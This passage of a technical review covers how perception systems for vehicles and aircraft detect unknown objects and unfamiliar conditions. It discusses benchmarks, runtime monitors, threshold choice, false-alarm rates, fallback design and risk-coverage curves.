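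The background class doesn't prevent this because, like a class called "other", it covers only what developers had examples of, such as grass, trees and sky. Dhamija and colleagues also point out that these detectors ignore the background probability, because it is higher than that of the correct class even for known objects. The detectors instead compare the probability of each known class with a threshold, so a region that scored 60% background and 35% car would count as a car at any threshold below 35%.

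Other designs have no background class. RetinaNet scores each known class separately, so all its probabilities can be low at once. However, the open space risk of each class is still unlimited, and unknown objects often get a confident label. The YOLO family of detectors calculates an "objectness" score, which its designers intended as the probability that a region contains a *known* object. The score is also high for many unknown objects, so it is closer to a measure of whether the region contains any object.

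That flaw in a detector of known objects helps in a search for unknown ones. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) estimate objectness from a hidden layer of an existing detector. Their method needs only minutes of training on hundreds of images, and they report that it finds unknown objects better than methods that require heavy retraining.

### Unknown objects without a box

Training can also teach a detector to overlook objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual goal as locating the known classes while ignoring all other objects and the background. If a training image shows an unlabelled sofa on the kerb, ignoring it counts as correct.

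The standard benchmark for unknown objects doesn't count those that the detector draws no box around. It runs the detector on images that should contain no known classes, treats every box as a mistake, and uses AUROC and FPR95 to measure how well a score identifies these mistakes. Montoya and colleagues ran this benchmark on a detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes. The detector drew no box in 59% of the images from one collection and 45% of those from another, so the benchmark figures came only from the remaining images.

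If a detector draws boxes around 40 of 100 unknown objects and the scoring method flags 36 of those boxes, the detection rate on the benchmark is 90% (36 of 40), although the system missed 64 of the 100 objects.

Montoya and colleagues removed the images that contained known classes (many showed people, or a dining table under the food). They then counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found and flagged. On average, the methods identified about 14% of the unknowns that resembled a known class, such as a fox for a detector trained to recognise dogs. For the least similar unknowns, the average was about 3% for methods that use class scores and about 9% for methods that use features. The results for the two groups are not fully comparable, because the first group was tested on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and the second on detectors trained on BDD100K.

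Near unknowns are the hard ones in image classification, but in object detection they are easier to find than far unknowns. A fox looks enough like a dog to get a box, even if the detector often labels it "dog". An object unlike any known class tends to get no box, so a better scoring method has nothing to score. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes, but presumably also more boxes around nothing.

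Newer detectors search for unknown objects directly. Joseph (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, set a task in which a detector must also learn new classes once they are labelled. On tests of this kind, *NEST* (2026) measures the share of unknown objects that get a box labelled "unknown". A box counts if its overlap with the object is at least half of the area the two cover together. The detector's largest gain was from 14.4% to 42.5% and its smallest from 28.7% to 29.8%, so it still missed more than half of the unknown objects in both cases. Part of the gain came from labelling more of the 100 boxes allowed per image as "unknown", and the measure doesn't penalise boxes that contain no object. With the same number of "unknown" boxes as competing detectors, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

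### Road anomalies, pixel by pixel

Other tests work on pixels instead of bounding boxes. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a street scene, and a detector scores how unfamiliar each pixel is.

The best-known tests of this kind are Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. One part of Fishyscapes consists of street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and another uses real photographs of small road obstacles, taken from the older Lost and Found dataset. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for varied, conspicuous anomalies and another for small, realistic hazards.

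Both tests use average precision, which summarises precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, over all thresholds. They also use the reversed version of FPR95, which counts *ordinary* pixels wrongly flagged.

Average precision is much stricter than AUROC when anomalies are small. Suppose anomalies cover 0.5% of the road, and a detector flags 90% of their pixels and only 1% of the ordinary ones. Then 69% of the pixels it flags are ordinary road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) shows this difference in practice. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, its method raised AUROC only from 93.6% to 96.0%, while average precision rose from 46.0% to 69.5%.

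Scores on the SegmentMeIfYouCan track for conspicuous anomalies are now high. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% and a reversed FPR95 of 2.9%, though an earlier method, Maskomaly, had already done about as well. On the track for small hazards, the new method beat Maskomaly by 4.7 points of average precision, but a method trained with sample outliers still had the best results overall. As with photographs, some of its lead may come from training outliers that resemble the ones in the test.

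These figures cover only part of each image. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) explains that the standard tests exclude everything except the road and the pavement, so a detector could flag every tree and balcony without lowering its score. The paper therefore also reports scores for whole frames from Lost and Found, which has complete labels for its 1,203 test images. A vehicle could also ignore everything off the road, but it would need a network to locate the road, and that network might be wrong about the area where an object such as a sofa lies.

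### A German network in other countries

Road-anomaly tests put new objects into fairly ordinary scenes. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) instead kept the known classes and changed the scenes. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images mostly from German cities, and ran them on other driving datasets with the same 19 classes. They used a Mahalanobis distance, calculated for each pixel from the network's class outputs, to choose which labels to reject.

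They measured labelling quality by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that the prediction and the true labels share, divided by the number that either one includes. They defined risk as 1 minus IoU and set a hypothetical safety requirement: a network had to get its risk down to 15% while still labelling at least half of the pixels. The ranges below cover the three networks:

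| Test images | IoU with nothing rejected | AUROC of the distance | Pixels still labelled at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 88–89% | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 72–79% | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 61–69% | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 61–73% | Under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 54–69% | Under 1% |

As the networks made more mistakes, the distance also became less reliable for identifying them. On the American images, a network could meet the 15% limit only by rejecting almost everything. With one network, rejecting more pixels sometimes raised the risk, because the detector was discarding correct labels. These are best-case figures, since the researchers tried 60 thresholds on each image, which a moving vehicle couldn't do.

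Country is only one possible explanation for the differences in results. The datasets also differ in camera position, image shape and labelling rules, and results on A2D2, which is German, were nearly as poor as on BDD100K. Results were best on KITTI-360, whose labelling process builds on that of Cityscapes. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair, but an engineer who plans to fit a trained network to a new vehicle faces the same mixture of changes. The researchers suggest dividing such tests by parts of the ODD and restricting the ODD wherever neither better training nor a detector reduces the risk enough.

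### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A vehicle can check whether anything solid is in its path without having to recognize the object. With a lidar, software can estimate the road surface from the scan, remove the points that lie on it, and group the rest into clusters. It then treats any cluster of sufficient height in the vehicle's path as an obstacle, even if the object is something unusual, such as a sofa. *Occupancy prediction* similarly divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes and estimates whether each one is free or full. A trained network that makes this estimate from camera images does not need a label for each type of object, though unfamiliar shapes can still mislead it.

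Like every detector of unknowns, this one relies on an assumption, in this case that hazards stick up from the road. Black ice, spilled oil, potholes and flooded lanes don't. Thin objects can also be hard to tell from the road at a distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them is about 12 centimetres at 20 metres and 31 centimetres at 50 metres. At 50 metres, at least two beams will hit a sofa 80 centimetres high, but a plank 10 centimetres thick may lie between two beams.

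The opposite error is braking for harmless things. An empty cardboard box can fill the same cubes as a concrete block, and a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of spray can also return laser pulses. If the system ignores small or sparse clusters to avoid these stops, it will miss some real hazards.

Shape and position are also poor guides to what an object will do next. A system that records only occupied space may not distinguish a child standing at the kerb from a litter bin of the same height. Tracking can show that neither is moving, but the vehicle needs to know the object's type to predict that the child might run into the road. A geometric check is therefore most useful alongside a classifier. The check can keep the system from treating an obstacle as background, and the classifier can predict the obstacle's movement if it belongs to a known class.

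### Known and unknown classes in four other kinds of data

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests open-set recognition on lidar data. The team recorded 52 driving scenes with a lidar and six cameras, by day and night and in rain and snow. Its networks learned 19 classes, such as car, road and building, and had to label every lidar point. For the tests, the team placed objects like office chairs, ladders and shopping carts on or beside the road, and also included objects it came across while driving. An object outside the 19 classes counts as unknown only if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it, so the scoring leaves out a bench or litter bin farther away.

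In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identified drones by their radio signals. They cut recordings into 3-millisecond slices and turned each slice into an image of signal strength by time and frequency. Twenty classes were known (19 types of drone or flight controller, plus background noise) and five types were unknown. Their detector is a version of OpenMax. A second network generates artificial signals, and the researchers retrain the classifier's last layer using the signals it misclassifies as examples of unknowns.

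*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three image collections, two from the Baltic Sea and one from a Swiss lake, with 10, 41 and 19 known classes. The classes held out as unknowns included other species groups as well as debris, bubbles, fibres and calibration beads. The researchers trained only one layer on top of a large pretrained network.

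Bakhtiarvand and colleagues divided 11,296 fifteen-second seizure recordings by type, treating the four most common types as known and the four rare types as unknown. In each of four rounds, they also left one of the common types out of training to see whether the detector would reject it.

| Data | Result on known classes | Best result on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar points | 41% mean IoU | AUROC 91.7% |
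| Drone radio | 95.1% correct | 96.1% rejected |
| Plankton, three collections | 96–98% correct | AUROC 88–92% |
| Seizures, rare types | 55–74% correct | AUROC 66% |
| Seizures, left-out common types | 55–74% correct | AUROC 58% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, measures and unknowns all differ. The drone figures also apply at one fixed setting, while AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

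### Good rankings, poor decisions

The lidar detector LIDO reached an AUROC of 91.7%, but it flagged 32.7% of the ordinary points when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Yan and colleagues then used a threshold fixed on separate scenes to decide which points were unknown, and measured how well those points matched the real unknown objects. The IoU was 1.07%, the best of any method they tried.

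The gap arises because unknown points are rare, averaging about 308 per test scan. As a rough example, if a scan has 300 unknown points among 100,000 labelled points, catching 95% of them means correctly flagging 285. If 32.7% of the other points are also flagged, that adds about 32,600 false alarms. The IoU is then 285 divided by about 32,900, or 0.9%. The false alarms also worsen results on the known classes, because a car point rejected as unknown is no longer labelled as a car. LIDO's mean IoU on the known classes fell from 41% to 23% once it could reject points.

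Before acting, a vehicle could require a cluster of flagged points or the same alarm in several consecutive scans, though the benchmark tests only single scans. Either requirement should remove many isolated errors but would help less when the detector keeps flagging a whole hedge.

The plankton study shows how a badly chosen threshold distorts a count. Ecologists want to know what share of a sample each group makes up, so Chen and colleagues measured distortion as half the sum of the absolute errors in all the shares, including the share of unknowns. If a sample is 50% copepods, 30% water fleas and 20% unknown, and the system reports 40%, 25% and 35%, the distortion is (10 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 15%.

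On their main collection, a threshold set to accept 95% of known images gave an average distortion of 13.5%. With the same scores, a threshold set to reject 95% of unknown images raised it to 69.5%, nearly all of it from known organisms being classified as "unknown". Choosing the threshold on simulated samples to minimize distortion, again with the same scores, reduced it to about 12%. This method needs simulated samples that resemble the real ones, including in their share of unknowns.

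The drone results look better on this point, partly because of the mix of test signals. About 84% of the signals that the system labeled unknown did come from unknown classes, in a test where a fifth of the classes were unknown. That percentage would be lower over a city where nearly every drone is a known model.

### High accuracy gives little warning

The plankton classifiers got at least 96% of known images right, but they gave 28%, 50% and 39% of the unknown images in the three collections a confidence above 90%. The errors also followed patterns. For instance, the classifier mostly labelled bivalves as gastropods and often labelled fibres as one group of copepods. A bloom of an unknown organism could therefore be recorded as a bloom of a known one, and averaging over more images wouldn't remove the error.

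Noise can sharply reduce a classifier's ability to detect unknown signals while barely changing its accuracy on known ones. When Gao and colleagues did not clean the drone signals first, their classifier still got 94.6% of the known signals right but recognised only 65.0% of the unknown ones, compared with 96.1% after cleaning. Across the four networks they tested, cleaning improved the recognition of unknowns by 24 to 35 points, while their improvement to OpenMax added about two points.

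Even the cleaned signals were fairly easy. Many came from drones hovering indoors, five metres from the receiver, and the researchers left out the outdoor recordings at medium and long range because some of those signals were very weak or missing. They also assumed that only one drone transmits at a time. The 96% is therefore little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar drone a kilometre away, a case where somebody would want to use it.

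The seizure results are weaker, and part of even that small success may have come from detectors reacting to an unfamiliar person's brain activity, since every patient with a rare seizure type was new to the network. When Bakhtiarvand and colleagues left one common type out of the training data, the energy score detected it with an AUROC of 60% in new patients but only 51%, practically chance, in patients whose other seizures had been used for training. Another type showed no such difference. The detectors also rejected almost none of the left-out seizures for most patients but many for a few, which an average over all recordings hides.

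The lidar test largely avoids this confusion because its known and unknown points come from the same scans, so an unfamiliar street would make both look strange.

### What carries over from one sensor to another

Classifiers for camera, microscope and radio data all give confident labels to unknown inputs, and all are sensitive to conditions. The Mahalanobis distance performed worse on foreign streets, noise impaired the drone detector, and the lidar networks were less accurate on known classes in the test scenes than in their validation scenes (LIDO's mean IoU fell from 58% to 41%). A detector of unknown objects may work in clear weather and fail in the rain, which separate tests for new objects and new conditions can miss.

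The best scoring method on one dataset or network may not be the best on another. The top softmax probability had the highest AUROC on all three plankton collections. On the rare seizure types, it was the worst of seven methods, with 55%, and Mahalanobis distance was the best. Mahalanobis distance came last on the common seizure types that had been left out, though the differences were small enough to be chance. With lidar, the ranking depended on the network, even on the same data. A method that flags points with low scores for every known class reached an AUROC of 90% with one network and 45% with another, where it rated unknown points as slightly more familiar than known ones.

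There is also no simple rule about similarity, as the contrast between image classifiers and object detectors showed. In two of the three plankton collections, the classifier was more confident about bubbles, beads and fibres than about unfamiliar organisms, although a person would find the objects easier to tell from plankton.

Adding a second sensor also helped less than one might expect. Yan and colleagues compared two lidar networks with versions that also used cameras. On familiar kinds of scene, the cameras improved the labelling of known classes by 2 points of IoU for one network and 13 for the other. In the test scenes, the first gain shrank to a quarter of a point and the second became a loss of nearly 3 points. The cameras also made all five unfamiliarity scores worse for the second network. Training the networks to combine sensors for labelling known classes evidently did not train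 them to recognise unknown objects.

Computing time was not the obstacle in the lidar or drone tests. On a powerful desktop graphics card, scoring a lidar scan added at most a quarter of a millisecond to the network's running time. The drone system needed about 80 milliseconds to record, process and classify a signal.

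## Runtime monitors built for vehicles and aircraft

Even when a detector is fast enough to score every lidar scan, a runtime monitor still has to decide from the scores whether to use the classifier's output. The vehicle needs something else to rely on when the monitor ignores that output.

### People at a landing site

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a monitor for an air taxi that uses a downward-facing camera to look for people at its landing site. If the object detector finds anyone there, the aircraft must not land. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its flight tests, in which a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi. The detector was a small YOLO model trained on aerial photographs and images from earlier flights.

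Following EASA's guidance, the team set one group of limits for the aircraft and a narrower one for the detector. The aircraft could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, while the detector's ODD stopped at 50 metres and 10 metres per second. The team based the detector's limits on the available training data and on engineering judgement. Five sub-monitors checked them:

| Sub-monitor | What it checks | Why it matters to the detector |
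|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Height above ground is 20 to 50 m, from satellite positioning and a terrain map | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | At most 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of straight down | Tilting changes a person's outline |
| Geofence | The aircraft is inside the area set for this phase of the flight | Other areas have backgrounds the detector hasn't learned |
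| Image properties | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are close to those of the training images | Unusual values can mean bad exposure, haze, low contrast or blur |

A safety switch treated the detector's output as trustworthy only if every check passed.

In October 2022, the team made twelve flights over an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. Some flights deliberately broke the limits by flying at 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images, chosen at random. Recall here is the share of labelled objects that the detector found:

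| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Only those inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

The limits were evidently sensible, since the detector did much better inside them. But the size of the gain depends on how often the drone flew outside the ODD, which the team decided. The monitor raises recall by discarding images, which doesn't necessarily help the aircraft find more people, because anyone in a discarded image is still on the landing site. Inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the labelled objects, and checks on altitude, speed, angle and location can't identify which ones.

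For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all inside the ODD, and the brightness, saturation and entropy of the images looked normal. But the edge measure never rose above 0.01 with the tape, while on the comparison flights it never fell below 0.1, so any threshold between those values would have separated them. This is a simple version of the dirty-lens problem, which Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera views also has to handle. The tape blurred the whole picture, though, whereas a single splash of mud over the landing spot might hardly change an average taken across the image.

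### Three monitors for a runway camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* classifies monitors by what they detect. An ODD monitor compares operating conditions with the specification, often using other sensors. An OOD monitor checks only the input, before the network processes it, for differences from the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's features or outputs for signs that this particular network is making a mistake.

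Under this scheme, softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance on features and ViM are all OMS monitors, although their inventors presented them as ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. The scheme classifies them this way because an alarm based on a network's features may result from an unfamiliar input or from the network's error on an ordinary one.

The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a small YOLO detector that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The images were synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met the ODD, so they discarded the rest. They tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

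Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, including whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor couldn't check this because the dataset has no weather records. The OOD monitor used DLR's four image properties. For the OMS monitor, the researchers recorded the range of last-layer values in groups of correct detections. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all these ranges.

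An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped it too loosely. The first two columns of figures are shares of all test images:

| Monitors in use | Errors still accepted | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
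| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors, which the researchers take as evidence that they complement one another. The last column, calculated from their figures, makes this look less impressive. Since 20.2% of all images contained an error, a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in that column. The ODD and OOD monitors scored barely higher, and only the OMS monitor clearly picked out errors. Three random monitors would also catch more errors together than any one of them alone. The comparison is harsh on the ODD monitor, however, which is meant to keep the network within specified conditions. When it rejects an image from outside those conditions, the rejection counts as a mistake in the table if the network happened to get the image right.

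The ranking reversed when the researchers corrupted the images with brightness changes, blur, fog or noise. With the weakest noise, the network misclassified 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting practically every image, while the OMS monitor caught about one in eight. The OOD monitor, which relies on simple image properties, also missed many errors under a medium frosted-glass blur. The network failed on 38.6% of those images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of the failures. The researchers conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

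### Conditions that no instrument measures

Altitude and speed are easy to measure, but an ODD may also mention faded lane markings, roadworks or signs that are hard to read. Vehicles have no dedicated sensors for these conditions, and training a separate recogniser for each would take a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, could recognise these conditions without task-specific training.

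The test set contained ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, scenery and weather. When given the whole list at once, GPT-4o identified the main concept in 40% of the images. Splitting the list among five prompts, each of which told the model to act as an expert in one area, such as weather, raised the figure to 59%. Adding instructions for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 73%. Another approach had the model name the type of road first and then consider only the things expected on such a road. Its accuracy was only 22%, probably because a mistake about the road type ruled out the right answer.

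Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for a vehicle to rely on, since an undetected condition could let the system operate where it shouldn't. The test was also fairly easy, because they had picked images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daytime. They counted false reports only in a second test, on a street-scene dataset with fewer and more common elements. GPT-4o found 92% of the elements, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98%, but only 71% of its reports were correct. In an ODD monitor, a false report could make the vehicle stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

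The four models Ünal and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The best method sent each image to the model five times, with about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions in total, which would be hard to do several times a second in a car. The researchers see more promise in offline work, such as checking a route against the ODD before any vehicle drives it.

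### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

An ODD or OOD monitor can reject an image that the network would have handled correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, however familiar the input is. In their view, researchers adopted unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, but it predicts error poorly.

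One difficulty is deciding when an input counts as unfamiliar. As Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Any brightness cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar images would be arbitrary, although each prediction could still be scored as right or wrong.

The other difficulty is that networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the dataset each image came from, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. In the 18 tests with new classes, even this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors.

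On a road the shortfall would be far greater, because unfamiliar objects are rare there. Suppose the vehicle that met 10,000 familiar objects and 5 unfamiliar ones classifies 93% of the familiar ones correctly. It makes 700 errors on familiar objects and 5 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch 5 of the 705 errors, or 0.7%. Those 5 could still matter more than the other 700, because mistaking a sofa for background is usually more dangerous than mistaking a van for a car.

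A monitor that only predicts errors has weaknesses. Developers have to build it from data they already have, so its predictions are least reliable in conditions they never recorded, as the runway monitor's poor results on noisy images show. It may also respond late. If a network classifies the first few cars correctly in fog that its ODD excludes, an ODD monitor would start the fallback as soon as the fog arrived, while even a perfect error predictor would not start it until the first mistake. And the vehicle can't determine from a warning that the label is probably wrong whether to clean its lens, slow down for the fog or steer around a sofa.

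Guérin and colleagues argue convincingly that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. That doesn't mean a system should drop its other checks. The later runway study, which Guérin and two of the same co-authors helped write, recommends using all three kinds.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different test, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal features lack the meaningful content that its final stage normally relies on. An image might look normal and produce a confident answer even though the network's internal features represented nothing resembling a runway. The paper also calls such inputs out-of-model-scope, so the term now has two meanings.

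### From a score to 1,800 alarms an hour

All these monitors compare a value with a threshold, which is usually set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are familiar, the monitor wrongly rejects about 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds.

Now suppose that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 80% of those:

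| | Frames per hour | Share rejected | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 35,996.4 | 5% | 1,799.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.6 | 80% | 2.9 |

Only 2.9 of about 1,803 alarms (0.16%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to accept 99.992% of familiar frames while still catching 80% of unfamiliar ones.

The best threshold for a monitor depends on what goes wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors against nine threats each, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers had tuned them on examples of the same threat that appeared in the test, which developers can't do for unknown threats. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone, including the ones the network got wrong, worked better than adding examples of the eight other threats.

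For that case Dang and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with the highest *g-mean*, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. This did better than the 95% rule on measures that balance the two kinds of mistake. But the g-mean doesn't account for how rare errors are. A threshold that accepts 80% of correct predictions and catches 70% of errors has a g-mean of 0.75, so it would be chosen over one that accepts 95% and catches 40%, which has a g-mean of 0.62. At 10 frames a second, the chosen threshold would produce about 7,200 false alarms an hour.

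### Agreement over several frames

One remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row before responding. If each familiar frame had an independent 5% chance of rejection, three consecutive false alarms would occur about 4.5 times an hour, and five about once every 90 hours.

However, consecutive frames aren't independent. At 100 km/h, a car moves less than three metres between frames, so an odd-looking hedge or a patch of glare appears in many of them. Suppose the 1,800 false alarms come from 90 such things, each visible for two seconds and rejected in all 20 frames. Waiting for five alarms in a row would still leave a false alarm for each of the 90.

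Averaging the scores runs into the same limit. If each frame's score has variance σ² and any two frames have correlation ρ, the average of n frames has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0 the variance keeps shrinking as n grows, but otherwise it never falls below ρσ². If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold stays where it was, averaging ten frames gives:

| Correlation between frames | Familiar ten-frame averages rejected | False alarms, at one decision a second |
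|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | One in about 2,800 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 48 an hour |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 125 an hour |

At a correlation of 0.8, ten frames contain about as much information as 1.2 independent frames. These correlations are made up, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on recorded drives.

Misses can also repeat from frame to frame. If a monitor catches 80% of unfamiliar frames and misses a random fifth of the frames showing each object, ten frames will almost certainly expose every object. But the monitor might instead catch four out of five objects in every frame and always miss the fifth, and then more frames wouldn't help. The car also keeps moving while the monitor waits. At 110 km/h and ten frames per second, it covers 31 metres in ten frames. Some of that movement is useful, because a closer view or a different angle gives the monitor information that another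 nearly identical frame would not.

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) includes an example requirement that, in 99% of ten-frame sequences taken at 10 frames a second, labelling quality must not drop below 80% in more than two frames. Henriksson couldn't test it because the dataset's images weren't labelled at a high enough frame rate.

### What the vehicle does next

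In DLR's design, the pilot is the fallback. A warning light comes on when the monitor filters out images, and a counter covers both the whole flight and the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can decide to abort. This part is still only a design, since the team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot. The design also depends on alarms being fairly rare, because a pilot would soon ignore a warning light that came on every two seconds.

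The warning must come before the aircraft reaches the limit, as with a handover to a driver. If an air taxi climbs at 2 metres per second and the pilot needs ten seconds to respond, a warning about the 50-metre limit must come at 30 metres. That is well inside the ODD, and on many flights the aircraft would level off before reaching 50 metres.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 describes a monitor that switches control from a complex function, such as a learned component, to a simpler recovery function. According to Torens and colleagues, the standard leaves the designer to decide when to switch and does not make clear whether the learned component may take over again afterwards. If it returns as soon as one frame looks normal, control can flip back and forth several times a second, but if it stays off for the rest of the flight, one false alarm ends the mission. A designer can compromise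 by setting a stricter condition for returning than for switching away, for example by switching after five bad frames in ten and returning only after 30 seconds without a bad frame.

The right fallback also depends on which mistake is more likely. If the detector wrongly reports a person on the landing site, the air taxi can hover and look again, ask a remote pilot or fly to another site. These options can run out, and someone who triggered false detections at several sites at once could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land. If the detector misses a person, the danger is immediate because the aircraft goes ahead with the landing.

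A car has no equivalent of hovering, and a sudden stop can itself cause a crash. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger, and suggest that the vehicle proceed with caution. With 1,800 alarms an hour, the first response has to be quick, such as checking the lidar for a solid object at that spot. The car can then slow down if the alarm persists, and stop only if it can't find a safe way past.

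### Risk-coverage curves

To turn these trade-offs into a requirement, engineers can plot *risk* against *coverage*. Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts. Risk is the error rate among the accepted ones, or 1 minus IoU when a network labels pixels. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. Here is an invented classifier that makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions:

| Threshold | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
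|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Loose | 900 | 54 | 90% | 6% |
| Medium | 800 | 32 | 80% | 4% |
| Strict | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% |

If the safety analysis allows a risk of at most 5% and the fallback can handle losing at most 30% of predictions, the medium threshold satisfies both limits. If the analysis allowed only 2%, no threshold would work, because the strict one loses 40% of predictions.

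The runway monitors look weak on this measure. Without them, coverage was 100% and risk was 20.2%. Using all three cut coverage to 59% but lowered risk only to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone reached a risk of 18.1% with 89% coverage, so adding the other two lowered coverage by 30 percentage points and risk by only 0.4 points.

Henriksson applied the method to a network that labels street scenes. On the network's training images, reducing the risk to 5% meant leaving 38% of the pixels unlabelled, and no threshold reduced it to 2%. When no threshold meets the requirement, the remaining choices are to relax it, train the network further or narrow the ODD.

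A risk-coverage curve also shows how far a system is from meeting a limit. Henriksson and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes against other driving datasets, with a limit of 15% risk at 50% coverage. For the best network to pass, the limit would have had to be 15.24% on A2D2 and 28.59% on the BDD100K images.

A curve applies only to the data used to produce it, so a developer needs a separate curve for each important part of the ODD, and ideally for each class. A network that leaves 38% of pixels unlabelled may be safe if those pixels are mostly sky and the edges of buildings, but it would be useless if they included most of the pedestrians.

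### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most valuable when it works on inputs the classifier gets wrong, but it may fail on those inputs too if developers build both from the same data. Suppose the people labelling the training images marked every parked trailer as background. The classifier would learn to ignore trailers, and a monitor fitted to its features would learn to treat that as normal.

The runway study shows that a monitor can catch a smaller share of errors when the network makes more of them. On ordinary test images, the OMS monitor caught 20% of the network's errors. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of the failures. One likely reason is that the monitor only examined boxes the network had drawn, so it had nothing to examine when noise hid the runway completely.

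Developers can remove some bad examples before fitting the monitor. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 would treat those mistakes as normal. With such images left out, one type of monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, averaged over 54 tests, with no real loss of precision. This wouldn't help with the trailers, because the network's predictions match their labels.

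A better safeguard is to give the monitor information that the classifier doesn't use. DLR's altitude check uses satellite positioning and a terrain map, so a blurred camera can't affect it. But the flight tests left out the independent hardware that certification would require. The detector and the monitors ran on the same onboard computer, so a single computer failure could have disabled both. Separate sensors can also fail together. Dense fog shortens the range of both a camera and a lidar, even though the lidar doesn't depend on the camera's training labels.

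## What the records of deployed vehicles show

Separate sensors are of little use if the software discards what they detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with lidar, radar and cameras detected a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her.

The official reports on this crash, and on later incidents with Waymo and Tesla vehicles, describe three kinds of failure. In a failure to detect, the system doesn't register an object or condition, or mistakes it for something else. In a failure to respond, it registers the hazard but does the wrong thing. In a failure to define the boundary, the system's stated limits include conditions where it can't drive safely, or nothing on the vehicle checks whether it is within those limits.

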